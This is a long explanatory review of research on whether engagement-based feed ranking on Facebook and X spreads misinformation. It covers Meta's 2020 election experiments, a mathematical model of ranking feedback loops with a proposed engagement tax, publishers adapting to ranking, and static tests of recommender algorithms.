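The rise in untrustworthy content is the best evidence that ranking can help. But it doesn't show that ranking by predicted engagement is harmless, because Facebook's feed didn't rank by engagement alone. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* attributes the rise to Meta's separate rule of demoting sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. Suppose that such sources supply 4 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed, that ranking by engagement alone would raise this to 6, and that the penalty then lowers it to 2.5. The experiment would show that the algorithm reduces exposure from 4 posts to 2.5, even though ranking by engagement had increased it by half.

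Facebook's ranked feed had more uncivil content but less content from untrustworthy sources. Milli and colleagues similarly found more anger in Twitter's ranked feed. Someone who used incivility as a proxy for false news would have drawn the wrong conclusion about untrustworthy sources from the Facebook experiment.

### What friends pass on

In a companion experiment, the same lead researchers removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds for three months. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about current news afterwards. Their political attitudes again did not measurably change. Andrew Guess explained that reshares include potentially misleading posts but even more content from trustworthy sources.

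This suggests that people's own sharing supplies a substantial part of the untrustworthy content on Facebook. It is hard to say how much, because the feed replaced the removed reshares with other posts. Iyer reports that the proportion of content from friends fell by ten percentage points, while groups gained eight and pages two. Some of the remaining untrustworthy content may have been among these replacements. Facebook's ranking had also affected which reshares people saw before the experiment, so the 30.6% combines the effects of friends and ranking.

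*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook during the US 2020 Election* (2024), another paper from the project, followed posts from person to person. As Iyer summarises it, a tiny minority of users, who tended to be older and more conservative, drove the spread of misinformation. It passed through longer chains of reshares than other content but spread more slowly, which conflicts with what Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter. The researchers covered only posts with at least 100 shares and relied on fact-checkers' labels. They also found that pages, which broadcast to large audiences, got more views per piece of misinformation than individual users did, so sharing between friends explains only part of the spread.

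In another of the project's experiments, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and cut the treated group's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. The cut reduced the misinformation these users saw but did not measurably change their belief in false claims.

### Facebook's emergency changes

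The chronological feed experiment overlapped with 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta introduced around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible on Facebook. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that these measures changed the control group's feed during the experiment and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm reduces misinformation, although the experiment partly measured an emergency version.

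Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem using separate data from Meta on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. They counted an outlet as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check rated its factual reporting as mixed or worse. The untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

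The main experiment found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 68.8% rise. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable portion of this difference, but they probably don't account for all of it. The drop in the ranked feed's untrustworthy share began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the three-month experiment. Even if the changes had cut that share by 24% for the entire experiment, and had no effect on the chronological feed, undoing them would still leave the share about 22% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

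This calculation is rough. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election could have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes. The public also doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

Science published a response from Guess and colleagues alongside the objection, according to a UMass Amherst press release (2024). Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That reasonably defends the experiment as a test of the feed Facebook was running in late 2020, but it doesn't show that the result applies to the everyday feed. Courthouse News reported that Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly disclosed changing its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed the matter widely.

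The objection also complicates the claim that algorithms add little. If Meta could cut the share of untrustworthy news by a quarter within weeks, then ranking has a large effect on exposure, and whether it raises or lowers exposure depends on the company's aims. Meta later withdrew the emergency measures. It also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. Rizoiu notes in the UTS essay that, without fact-checking, Meta can no longer identify untrustworthy sources there as it did in 2020. The 2020 results may therefore be of little use for judging Facebook today.

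### A few users for three months

Guess and colleagues changed the feeds of some participants, while more than 200 million other American accounts kept the ranked feed. An experiment of this kind measures the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. The usual analysis assumes that a participant's results don't depend on which feed other people have. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, explain that this assumption may fail on a social platform because people's choices affect what others see. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found in a ranked feed and shared.

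A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each person who sees a false story spreads it to an average of 0.8 more people by sharing it. The story's expected audience is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5 people for each initial viewer. Now suppose a new ranking rule makes people a quarter less likely to see what a friend has shared. If only one user gets the new rule, that user's exposure through friends falls by a quarter, because the friends go on sharing as before. If everyone gets it, each viewer spreads the story to only 0.6 more people, and the expected audience falls to 2.5. This is a cut of one half, twice what the one-user experiment would have measured.

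The error could also go in the other direction. Chronological feeds increased the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook, so if everyone had used them, people would have had more such content to share. But participants with chronological feeds also spent less time on the platform and reacted to fewer posts, which would have slowed the spread of everything. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would have been larger. The experiment also couldn't measure any change in what publishers produce, which Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, regards as the neglected part of the question.

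The three-month switch may also have been too short or come too late. The participants had already used ranked feeds, many of them for years, and any effect on their attitudes might have outlasted the switch. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Its experiment ran on X for about seven weeks in 2023 and included people who had been using the chronological feed by choice. When these people switched to the ranked feed, their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The views of people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change measurably.

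Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. The Meta experiment only switched the ranking off, so it could have found no effect on attitudes even if the ranking had changed them earlier. But only about a quarter of the X participants started on the chronological feed, and people who reject a platform's default may respond differently from others.

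### Time on social media and false beliefs

If ranked feeds misled many people, heavy social media users might be worse at telling true claims from false ones. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, looked for this pattern in two groups of Americans who answered repeated surveys and let the pollster YouGov track their devices. The first group answered five surveys around the 2020 election, and the second answered seven between December 2020 and June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The tracking data covered 624 people in the first group and 1,010 in the second.

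Before each survey, the researchers found news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. They turned the central claims of some true stories and some false ones into short statements, and participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers used these ratings to score how well each person separated the true statements from the false ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; the average was around 0.75.

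They then compared the scores with tracked use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, measured as time spent, number of visits and number of different hours in which a person visited. The statistical model separated differences between people from changes in the same person over time, which helps to rule out stable traits such as education as an explanation. None of the tracked measures was significantly related to the score on any platform, including among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both groups, as did those who reported using Twitter more in the pandemic group, but the tracking data did not show these links.

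An experiment from the Meta project slightly qualifies this view. Researchers paid some Facebook users to stay off the platform for six weeks before the 2020 election. Iyer reports that these users became slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, but knew less about current news. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Any harm Facebook did to people's ability to recognize misinformation over those weeks was tiny.

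Neither study tested ranking. Someone on Facebook for two hours a day may be reading a ranked feed, sending messages or arguing in a group, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that time spent doesn't distinguish between these activities. Nearly everyone on a platform also sees some form of its ranking, so comparing light users with heavy users can't show what would happen under a different ranking rule.

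A ranking rule could also double the number of false stories in people's feeds without changing anyone's beliefs, if users recognised the stories as false or already agreed with them. The null result is good evidence against the idea that social media use greatly affects the average person's judgement, but it is weak evidence about how far false news travels.

It is weaker still for the people with the most exposure. If the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users were represented in proportion, the election group's tracking data would include about 16 of them, too few to learn much about them. Li and colleagues also say that a small group of heavy consumers may differ from everyone else, and that platforms with looser moderation, such as Truth Social, may have different effects.

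### Reactions to mock posts

The case against engagement ranking also depends on false posts drawing more reactions than true ones, and a small experiment casts some doubt on this. In *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026), 203 adults rated mock social media posts that were either true or false, and either written as clickbait or not. Participants said they were unlikely to interact with any of the posts, especially clickbait. They expressed less interest in engaging with false posts than with true ones, but were no less willing to share them.

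If real users behaved this way, X's formula would tend to rank false posts lower, because they would earn fewer points from likes and replies and no more from reposts. This would also fit Li and Gao's data, in which low-credibility posts received about a third as many views as mainstream ones. But a false post that people share as readily as a true one can still spread just as far through their followers.

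The design makes it hard to apply these results to a live feed. Participants reported what they would do, and no one else would see their choices. The mock posts did not come from a friend or a favourite commentator. Participants also rated how truthful and credible the posts were, and being asked about truth may make people more careful than they are when scrolling. Vosoughi and colleagues, by contrast, counted real retweets, and Mosleh and colleagues measured real engagement with links to low-quality sites.

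Average intentions are also a poor guide to what a ranker learns. Most people ignore most posts, so a ranker depends on the few who react. A false story that 95% of users dislike can do well if the system shows it to the other 5%. The false stories that reach many people on a real platform are also the few that succeeded out of many more that failed. A set of mock posts doesn't reproduce this selection, so false posts could be less engaging on average while the most successful ones do very well.

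## The view that the harm builds up over time

Most of the studies so far measure what a ranking rule does immediately or within a few months. Other researchers expect the main harm to come later. People click more often on items near the top of a list, and a list ordered by popularity moves an item up when people click on it, so a small early advantage can grow. If misleading items draw slightly more likes and shares than accurate ones, the difference in exposure might be too small to notice among the first few hundred readers but large among the next few thousand.

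*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, Journal of Public Economics, 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The supply of news in the model is fixed. Clementson argues that the supply changes on real platforms, because publishers learn from the ranking what to produce.

### The model

The model concerns a question with a numerical answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Nobody knows the true answer, θ, but each user has a private signal, which is an estimate of it. The users' estimates form a bell curve centred on θ. The platform lists a fixed set of news items, each containing its own estimate, and these form a second bell curve centred on θ. Neither users nor publishers are biased on average.

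Users arrive one at a time, and each clicks on one item. Before clicking, a user can see which side of a neutral point an item is on, for instance whether it is for or against the vaccine, but not how far from that point it is. Most users prefer items on their own side. According to Germano and colleagues, an item is also β times as likely to get the click as an otherwise identical item one place lower in the ranking, with β between 1 and 2.

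After reading the item, the user may like or share it. Two things have to be true for this to happen. The item's estimate must lie within half a standard deviation of the user's own, and the user must be the kind of person who likes or shares things at all. People with more extreme opinions are more likely to be that kind of person. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability is

p = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

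where d is the distance between the user's opinion and the neutral point, in standard deviations of user opinion. Someone exactly at the neutral point never shares anything. The probability is 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The platform then updates the item's popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform chooses to give likes and shares. The next user sees the items in their new order, and the process repeats.

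Only the order of the list changes from one user to the next. Opinions stay fixed, and the platform ranks by a running count, so it has no trained model to update. This ranking is more like a "most popular" list than X's feed, which ranks posts by the reactions it predicts from each viewer.

### Overtaking from below

An invented example shows how the advantage grows. Two articles take the same side, so readers can't tell them apart before clicking. One gives the true figure, which is also the neutral point, and the other is off by one standard deviation of user opinion. Suppose three-quarters of all clicks go to items on the reader's own side. The model's formulas then imply 1.5 likes or shares per 100 clicks for the accurate article and 12.6 for the slanted one, because people who agree with the accurate article rarely share anything.

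Let β be 1.5, so that the upper article gets 60 of every 100 clicks, and let η be 10.

| Points gained per 100 readers | Accurate article on top | Slanted article on top |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate article | 69 | 46 |
| Slanted article | 91 | 136 |

The slanted article gains points faster than the accurate one even when it is in the lower position. If the accurate article starts 100 points ahead, its lead shrinks by about 22 points per 100 readers, and the slanted article overtakes it after roughly 460. From then on, the slanted article gets 60% of the clicks instead of 40%, and its lead grows by 90 points per 100 readers. A researcher checking the list after 400 readers would still find the accurate article on top.

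If the platform counted only clicks (η = 0), the accurate article would have kept its lead, as would a slanted article with the same head start, because the higher-ranked article gets more clicks. The feedback between rank and clicks preserves a lucky early lead, but it favours slanted articles only when the platform also counts likes and shares.

### The long-run result

Germano and colleagues then ask how clicks would settle on average over many repetitions, each with a new set of users and items. Their approximate answer is

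clicks on items with signal y ∝ (1 + η · μ(y)) · f(y)

Here f(y) is the supply of items with that signal, and μ(y) is their sharing propensity, the expected number of likes and shares per click. When η is 0, clicks follow supply. As η rises, clicks increasingly follow what people like and share.

The table applies this formula to single items at different distances from the truth, with the same assumptions as before.

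| Distance from the truth, in standard deviations of user opinion | Likes and shares per 100 clicks | Relative clicks, η = 0 | η = 10 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 1 | 2.3 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The largest gains go to items that are extreme enough to attract active users but moderate enough to attract many of them. The most extreme items gain less. People who agree with an item three standard deviations from the mean would share it eagerly, but there are hardly any such people.

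Germano and colleagues use this formula to prove that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. They define misinformation as the average distance between θ and the items people click on, and polarisation as a measure of how far apart the two sides are in what they read. The proof requires that news items be no more spread out than users' opinions. Otherwise many items would lie so far out that few people would share them, and the effect could shrink or reverse.

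In Germano and colleagues' simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Clicks formed a single hump around the truth at the start and two humps, one on each side of it, at the end. They call this "crowding out the truth". Accurate items are still in the list but lower down, where fewer people click.

The long-run formula also implies a limit on the harm. However large η becomes, the ratio of clicks between two items can't exceed the ratio of their sharing propensities. If false stories drew 17 shares per 100 clicks and true ones drew 10, a false story could end up with at most 1.7 times as many clicks as a true one. On average, then, the advantage grows and levels off without one kind of item taking over.

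### How strong the loop is

Germano and colleagues describe the exact long-run ranking of more than two items as an open problem. Their formula therefore assumes that an item's average position improves in a straight line with its popularity, meaning the score it would earn if position had no effect on clicks. This is exact for two items. For larger sets, they checked the assumption with simulations of 20 items and 5,000 users, repeated 1,000 times, and the results lay close to a straight line.

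If this shortcut holds, a researcher could predict the average long-run ranking without running the loop, by showing people the items in random order and recording how often they share each one. This static test would reveal the harm before it built up, but counting slanted items near the top of the feed on the first day would not.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the text, an item one place higher is β times as likely to get the click. In the published formula, the advantage per place is the Mth root of β, where M is the number of items. With 20 items and β at 1.5, the top item is about 2,200 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one under the first version, and 1.47 times as likely under the second.

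Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) used the stronger formula in the working paper, also called *Ranking for Engagement*, but switched to the weaker one partway through their proof. The published article uses the weaker formula throughout but reports the same simulation results, which don't fit it. Under the weaker formula, the top item always gets less than twice as many clicks as the bottom one, so even a list sorted perfectly from farthest from the truth to closest could raise the average distance from 2.4 to no more than about 2.8. The reported figure is 3.6, so the simulation probably used the stronger formula.

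The same limit applies to the long-run formula. In the table, an item one standard deviation out gets more than five times as many clicks as an accurate one when η is 100, which the weaker click rule doesn't allow. The proof gives every item a minimum number of clicks regardless of its popularity, which the simpler proportional formula leaves out. The proof therefore supports the direction of the effect when position matters little, and the simulation supports it when position matters a great deal. Neither shows how large the effect is on a platform, because Germano and colleagues did not estimate β from any platform's data.

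### Distance from the truth and false claims

Misinformation in this model means distance from the truth, which is different from false news. A careful study with an unlucky sample would count as misinformation, but a fabricated interview that gave roughly the right figure would not. The model has no publishers who lie and no claims that a fact-checker could judge true or false.

The model also places the truth in the middle of both opinion and news, so views and items further from the truth are also more extreme. That is plausible for some questions and wrong for others, as when most people underestimate a new danger and the few who are alarmed are right. Germano and colleagues report that small gaps between the truth and the neutral point don't change the results qualitatively, but large ones may. If the truth lay far from the neutral point, people with accurate views would be among the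 most active sharers, and a higher η could move accurate items up the ranking.

The result depends just as much on who shares. Germano and colleagues also tried a version with the same feedback loop in which everyone is equally likely to share an item they agree with. Since more people hold views near the truth than far from it, accurate items get the most shares. Raising η from 0 to 100 in this version cut the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7 and also reduced polarisation.

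Germano and colleagues defend the first version with data on political news from two studies. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied more than 10 million American Facebook users and found that people at the two ideological ends shared a disproportionate amount of the politics and other hard news, but not of the sport or entertainment. Braghieri and colleagues found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to collect at least 100 shares. These findings are good evidence that partisans share more, but little evidence about accuracy, because a strongly partisan article can be correct. Germano and colleagues suggest that the second version fits subjects such as restaurant reviews, or the early weeks of COVID-19, when people passed on practical information that had not yet become political.

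One can apply the long-run formula to false news in the strict sense by replacing extremity with falsehood. The result then depends on whether false stories earn more likes and shares per click than true ones. The retweets that Vosoughi and colleagues counted suggest they do, but Vijaykumar's experiment with mock posts suggests they don't, in which case the loop would give false posts no advantage. In Li and Gao's data the answer depends on the type of reaction, and a platform that gave its extra weight to replies might push unreliable sources down. The loop enlarges any existing difference in reactions, so modelling it can't settle the earlier disagreement about what that difference is.

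The basic model also leaves out any effect of reading on the reader. Each user clicks once and leaves with the same opinion as before. Germano and colleagues argue that their measure is still informative as long as people move towards what they read. But a reader who came to agree with a slanted article would be more likely to share the next one, which would strengthen the loop, while a reader who got tired of slanted articles would weaken it.

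### Separate lists for each side

In an extension of the model, the platform divides users into two groups by the side they take and gives each group its own list. Clicks and shares by one group count for less in the other group's list, and with full personalisation they don't count at all. Engagement and polarisation rise because people see more items from their own side near the top and share more of them, but misinformation hardly changes.

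The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a left-leaning reader used to click on an item 3 points to the right of the truth, and a right-leaning reader on one 3 points to the left. After personalisation, each clicks on the other's item. The two sides now read more different things, but both items are still 3 points away, so the average distance from the truth has not changed.

Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, found that filter bubbles increase misinformation in their model of sharing. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2022), in an early version of their article called *Crowding Out the Truth?*, attribute the difference to the lack of fact-checking in their own model. Users in Acemoglu's model are less afraid of being called out when their audience is like-minded, a fear that Germano's model leaves out. Germano's finding that personalisation leaves misinformation unchanged therefore applies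 only where people would not have corrected one another anyway.

### A tax on likes and shares

In the model, the platform wants as much engagement as possible, so it sets η as high as it can. Someone who cared only about misinformation and polarisation would set it near zero. Germano and colleagues treat this gap as the result of an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on others. An active user's like changes what everyone else sees, and the platform does not bear the cost. They propose an "engagement tax", a charge of τ that the platform pays for each like or share. The platform's payoff becomes

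clicks + likes and shares − τ × likes and shares

The tax is appealing because a regulator would only have to count likes and shares, which an auditor can check. It would not have to judge whether anything is true or tell the company how to write its algorithm. The revenue could go back to users. A government could also restrict advertising income from highly viral posts, which would have a similar effect.

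Germano and colleagues conclude that the platform's preferred η falls as the tax rises. In their model, though, η stays at its maximum while τ is below 1 and drops to zero once τ exceeds 1. Every user clicks exactly once, so total clicks are fixed, and the payoff is a constant plus (1 − τ) times the number of likes and shares. If τ is 0.5, the platform earns half as much from each like but still gains from having as many as possible. If τ is 1.5, each like costs more than it brings in, so the platform would also gain by removing the like button, although Germano and colleagues present the tax as a way to avoid banning likes. A gradual response would require something the model lacks, such as users who leave when the feed gets worse or likes that become less valuable as they accumulate.

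The tax would also fall on accurate posts. When everyone is equally likely to share, likes help good information rise, and Germano and colleagues see no need for a tax. They suggest charging more for politics or health, where errors do more damage. But someone would then have to decide which posts are political, and that is some of the classification the tax was meant to avoid. A platform could also offset a lower η by personalising its lists more heavily, and they accept that a regulator might have to control both.

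### When publishers learn from the feed

All these calculations hold the supply of news, f(y), fixed, so publishers don't change what they write when their articles rank low. In a November 2026 commentary, Clementson, a journalism researcher at the University of Georgia, argues that they do adapt. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn "what travels", and the information available to everyone gradually changes, in his account. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection. Publishers try different approaches, and the approaches that reach more people become more common.

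Clementson attributes the mixed results of the experiments on Facebook and X to differences between platforms, populations and moments. He argues that such results are compatible with serious risks to the wider supply of information. Even if a feed changed no reader's mind in three months, it could be changing what publishers write.

Including publishers' response to clicks in the model makes a large difference. Suppose that 20 of every 100 articles are slanted and that each slanted article gets twice as many clicks as an accurate one. Publishers then match the mix of next month's articles to this month's clicks.

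| Month | Slanted share of articles | Slanted share of clicks | Clicks divided by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 1.20 |

The share of clicks going to slanted content would have stayed at 33% if the supply had been fixed. It keeps rising towards 100% because the supply follows clicks, even though the ranking rule and the readers are the same every month.

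The last column shows why an audit could miss this. A chronological feed shows whatever publishers supply, so it fills up with slanted articles too. An auditor who used it as the baseline would find that ranking amplified slanted articles by 67% in the first month but only 20% in the fourth, and might conclude that the problem was going away. Milli and colleagues gave a similar warning about angry tweets.

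Real publishers would adapt more slowly. If only a tenth of their output followed clicks each month, the slanted share of articles would rise from 20% to 24% after three months and 39% after a year. Some would hardly adapt at all, because they would lose subscribers if they were less accurate or because they care about accuracy. For others, slanted articles would lose their appeal once everyone wrote them. The runaway growth in the example depends on the assumption that the advantage in clicks never shrinks.

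There is some evidence that people who post respond to ranking. For example, X labels posts that fish for replies, which it would have little reason to do if nobody tried to exploit the ranking weights. But the labels don't show how common the behaviour is, and people who fish for replies aren't necessarily spreading falsehoods.

The effect of ranking is also hard to separate from the effect of audience feedback. Kevin Munger, who writes the blog *Never Met a Science*, thinks that feedback from audiences to producers is "by far the largest effect" on social media. He is sceptical of the attention paid to algorithms, which he thinks benefits companies that sell advertising by promoting their algorithms. Even in a chronological feed, writers can see which posts draw likes and learn to write more like them. Ranking strengthens this feedback by making successful posts more successful. To measure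 ranking's effect, a researcher would need to compare what the same publishers produced before and after a change in the ranking weights, ideally alongside publishers who depend little on the platform, and check the accuracy of their claims as well as their tone.

The amount of unreliable news on X gives only a rough indication of whether harm has built up. Links to low-credibility sources were still rare in Li and Gao's 2024 election data, after about eight years of ranked timelines. If ranking had strongly rewarded such sources, we might expect more of these links by then. But Li and Gao have no earlier count for comparison, and a count like theirs would miss a mainstream outlet that had kept its good rating while making its headlines more alarming.

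If publishers learn from ranking, they should also learn from penalties. Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders gave publishers a reason to avoid fact-checkers' verdicts, at least until Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States. The chronological feed experiment could not count the false stories that publishers had decided not to run.

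## What static tests of recommenders have found

In a static test, researchers examine a recommender before it can change what people read or what publishers write. To test for false news, they usually train several recommenders on a record of what people shared, have each choose perhaps ten stories for every user, and count the false ones. These tests compare whole algorithms, most of them much simpler than X's, whereas Li and Gao's one-step estimate changed only one part of X's ranker.

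### Counting the false items in a list

The record is a table with a row for each user and a column for each story. A cell contains a 1 if the user shared the story and is otherwise empty. The simplest algorithm, popularity ranking, recommends the stories with the most 1s, so nearly everyone gets the same list. A user-based method finds people whose sharing resembles the user's and recommends what they shared. An item-based method finds stories shared by the same people as the stories the user has already shared. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each story with a short series of numbers, adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the table as closely as possible, and uses them to fill in the empty cells. The last three methods are all types of collaborative filtering, which learns from patterns of sharing and does not use the text of the stories.

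Two measures are common. The misinformation count is, despite its name, a proportion: the number of false items in a user's list divided by the length of the list. The misinformation ratio difference (MRD) compares the list with the user's own past:

MRD = false share of past sharing − false share of the list

Suppose a user has shared 20 stories, 6 of them false, and the recommender's list of ten contains 4 false stories. The misinformation count is 0.4, and the MRD is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A negative value means the list has a larger share of false stories than the user's past shares do. If the list had 2 false stories instead, the MRD would be +0.1.

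The sign is easy to misread because papers subtract in different orders. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), a positive value means that the recommender shows too much misinformation. The baseline is also different, since it is the share of misinformation in the whole system rather than in the user's history.

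Researchers average both measures over everyone, which can hide large differences between users. If one user's list is 20 percentage points worse than their past sharing and another's is 20 points better, their average MRD is zero.

### COVID-19 claims on Twitter

Both measures come from Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*. They combined several collections of fact-checked claims into a list of 59,525 falsehoods, then searched for these in the timelines of Twitter users who had spread false claims about COVID-19. The final dataset covered 2,921 users, about a million items and 1.1 million interactions (posts or retweets).

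Users had shared about 380 items each on average, of which between 1 and 15 were false. To see what would happen if false items were more common, Fernández and colleagues made three altered versions of the record, deleting items with the aim of making 20%, 50% or 80% of each user's profile false. They then ran five algorithms on every version. The table shows the average false share of the top-ten lists.

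| | Unaltered | 20% target | 50% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 75.7% |
| Popularity | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matrix factorisation | 4.0% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Item-based | 1.3% | 6.3% | 11.2% | 62.7% |
| User-based | 5.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% | 76.6% |

In the altered versions, popularity ranking recommended only false stories, and matrix factorisation recommended almost nothing else. Fernández and colleagues point out that when every user must have a minimum share of false items, the most popular items are likely to be false.

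In the 50% version, 13% of randomly chosen items were false, so roughly 750 of the 5,761 items must have been false. Half of the 10,084 interactions involved those items, which is nearly seven interactions each, compared with about one each for the other 5,000 or so items.

The deletions caused this imbalance. Judging by the totals, the 50% version kept nearly all the interactions with known falsehoods but only about one in 220 of the others, so a harmless story with 220 shares in the original record would have kept about one. Almost all the stories available to popularity ranking were therefore false, and its score of 100% is weak evidence about real feeds.

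Matrix factorisation is supposed to suit each user's tastes, but it followed popularity almost completely, although it drew on a wider range of false stories. The user-based method also moved closer to popularity when it consulted more neighbours. In the 20% version, its lists were about 5% false with 10 neighbours and 24% with 100. An algorithm that relies on popularity will promote false stories if those are what people share most, so Fernández and colleagues advise using fewer neighbours.

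On the unaltered record, how harmful popularity ranking looked depended on the length of the list. Only 0.2% of its top ten items were false, but 9.8% of its top 20 were, the highest share of the five algorithms. About two false stories must have sat between 11th and 20th place on nearly everyone's list.

The choice of users limits the study further. Fernández and colleagues started with 476 tweets containing false claims and selected the users who had posted them and a sample of those who had retweeted them, so everyone in the data had shared at least one false claim. Most people on a real platform rarely share false news, and their sharing would have helped true stories become popular. The selection also makes the MRD look better. On the unaltered record, about 3% of the average user's past items were false, compared with 0.1% of all items, so even a random list scored well. For a user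 who had never shared anything false, the MRD could only be zero or negative.

Fernández and colleagues also did not run a held-out test, in which a recommender has to predict shares that researchers hid from it during training. They had so little data on false items that they trained on all their data, so they could not tell whether anyone would have wanted the recommendations. A recommender can avoid false news by suggesting obscure stories that nobody would read, and the random recommender did roughly that.

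They went one step beyond a static test. Starting from the 20% version, they assumed that every user accepted the top three recommendations, retrained the algorithms and produced new lists. The user-based lists went from 21% to 36% false, while those from matrix factorisation stayed at about 98–99%. If users had instead accepted three items from matrix factorisation, the user-based lists would have been 76% false in the next round. This suggests that a modest difference in the first round can grow. However, the simulated users accepted whatever was at the top of the list, true or false, whereas real users can ignore a story and a recommender could learn from that.

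### From lists to cascades

Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, ran a held-out test and simulated what happens after people receive their recommendations. They used two existing collections of Twitter data and did not change the proportion of false stories in either. The PolitiFact collection had 1,028 users and 542 political stories, 322 of which fact-checkers had rated false. The HealthStory collection had 5,406 users and 1,690 health stories, of which 472 counted as false because reviewers had scored them below 3 out of 5. A low score may reflect poor reporting rather than false claims.

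They tested seven algorithms, including the five that Fernández and colleagues had used. The content-based method recommends stories whose words resemble those in the stories a user has shared. The network-based method is a form of matrix factorisation in which the numbers representing each user depend on those representing the accounts they follow.

For the held-out test, Pathak and colleagues hid the last story each user had shared and checked where it ranked in the top ten recommendations. A story in first place scored 1, one in fourth place scored a quarter, and one outside the list scored zero. Collaborative filtering predicted these stories best in both collections, though popularity ranking also did well on PolitiFact. Collaborative filtering also put more false news in the lists than the popularity, content-based or network-based methods did.

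Collaborative filtering's lists contained about as much false news as random ones, and its MRD was close to zero, so it mostly gave people the same mixture they had been sharing rather than amplifying false news. That mixture had an unusually high share of false stories, which made up 59% of the PolitiFact collection and 28% of HealthStory. Links to low-credibility sources were rare in Li and Gao's election data.

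Pathak and colleagues then simulated how each false story would spread. Everyone who had the story in their top ten shared it, and their followers could then pass it on. These first sharers are called "seeds". In the threshold model, a user shares a story once a randomly set proportion of the accounts they follow have shared it. In the independent cascade model, each followed account that has shared the story gets one chance to persuade the user to share it. The researchers ran every simulation 100 times. The table shows the average percentage of users, including seeds, who had shared a false story by the end.

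| | PolitiFact, threshold | PolitiFact, independent | HealthStory, threshold | HealthStory, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 52.4% | 73.3% | 28.0% | 46.0% |
| Network-based | 36.0% | 64.3% | 99% | 99% |
| Matrix factorisation | 14.9% | 56.3% | 1.9% | 40.8% |
| User-based | 13.9% | 54.6% | 1.8% | 41.6% |
| Item-based | 12.0% | 52.4% | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| Content-based | 7.3% | 48.0% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

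Popularity and network-based ranking had put less false news in the lists than collaborative filtering, yet here they spread it furthest. The order changed because the misinformation count measures the share of false stories in the lists, not how many users start with the same story. For example, if popularity ranking gives 1,000 users the same ten-item list with one false story in it, the misinformation count is only 0.1, but that story starts with 1,000 seeds. If collaborative filtering instead gives each user five false stories, drawn evenly from a pool of 250, the count is 0.5, but each story starts with only 20 seeds.

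Pathak and colleagues give a similar explanation for the network-based method. The method tends to recommend the same stories to people who follow one another, and in HealthStory it recommended the most popular stories to almost everyone.

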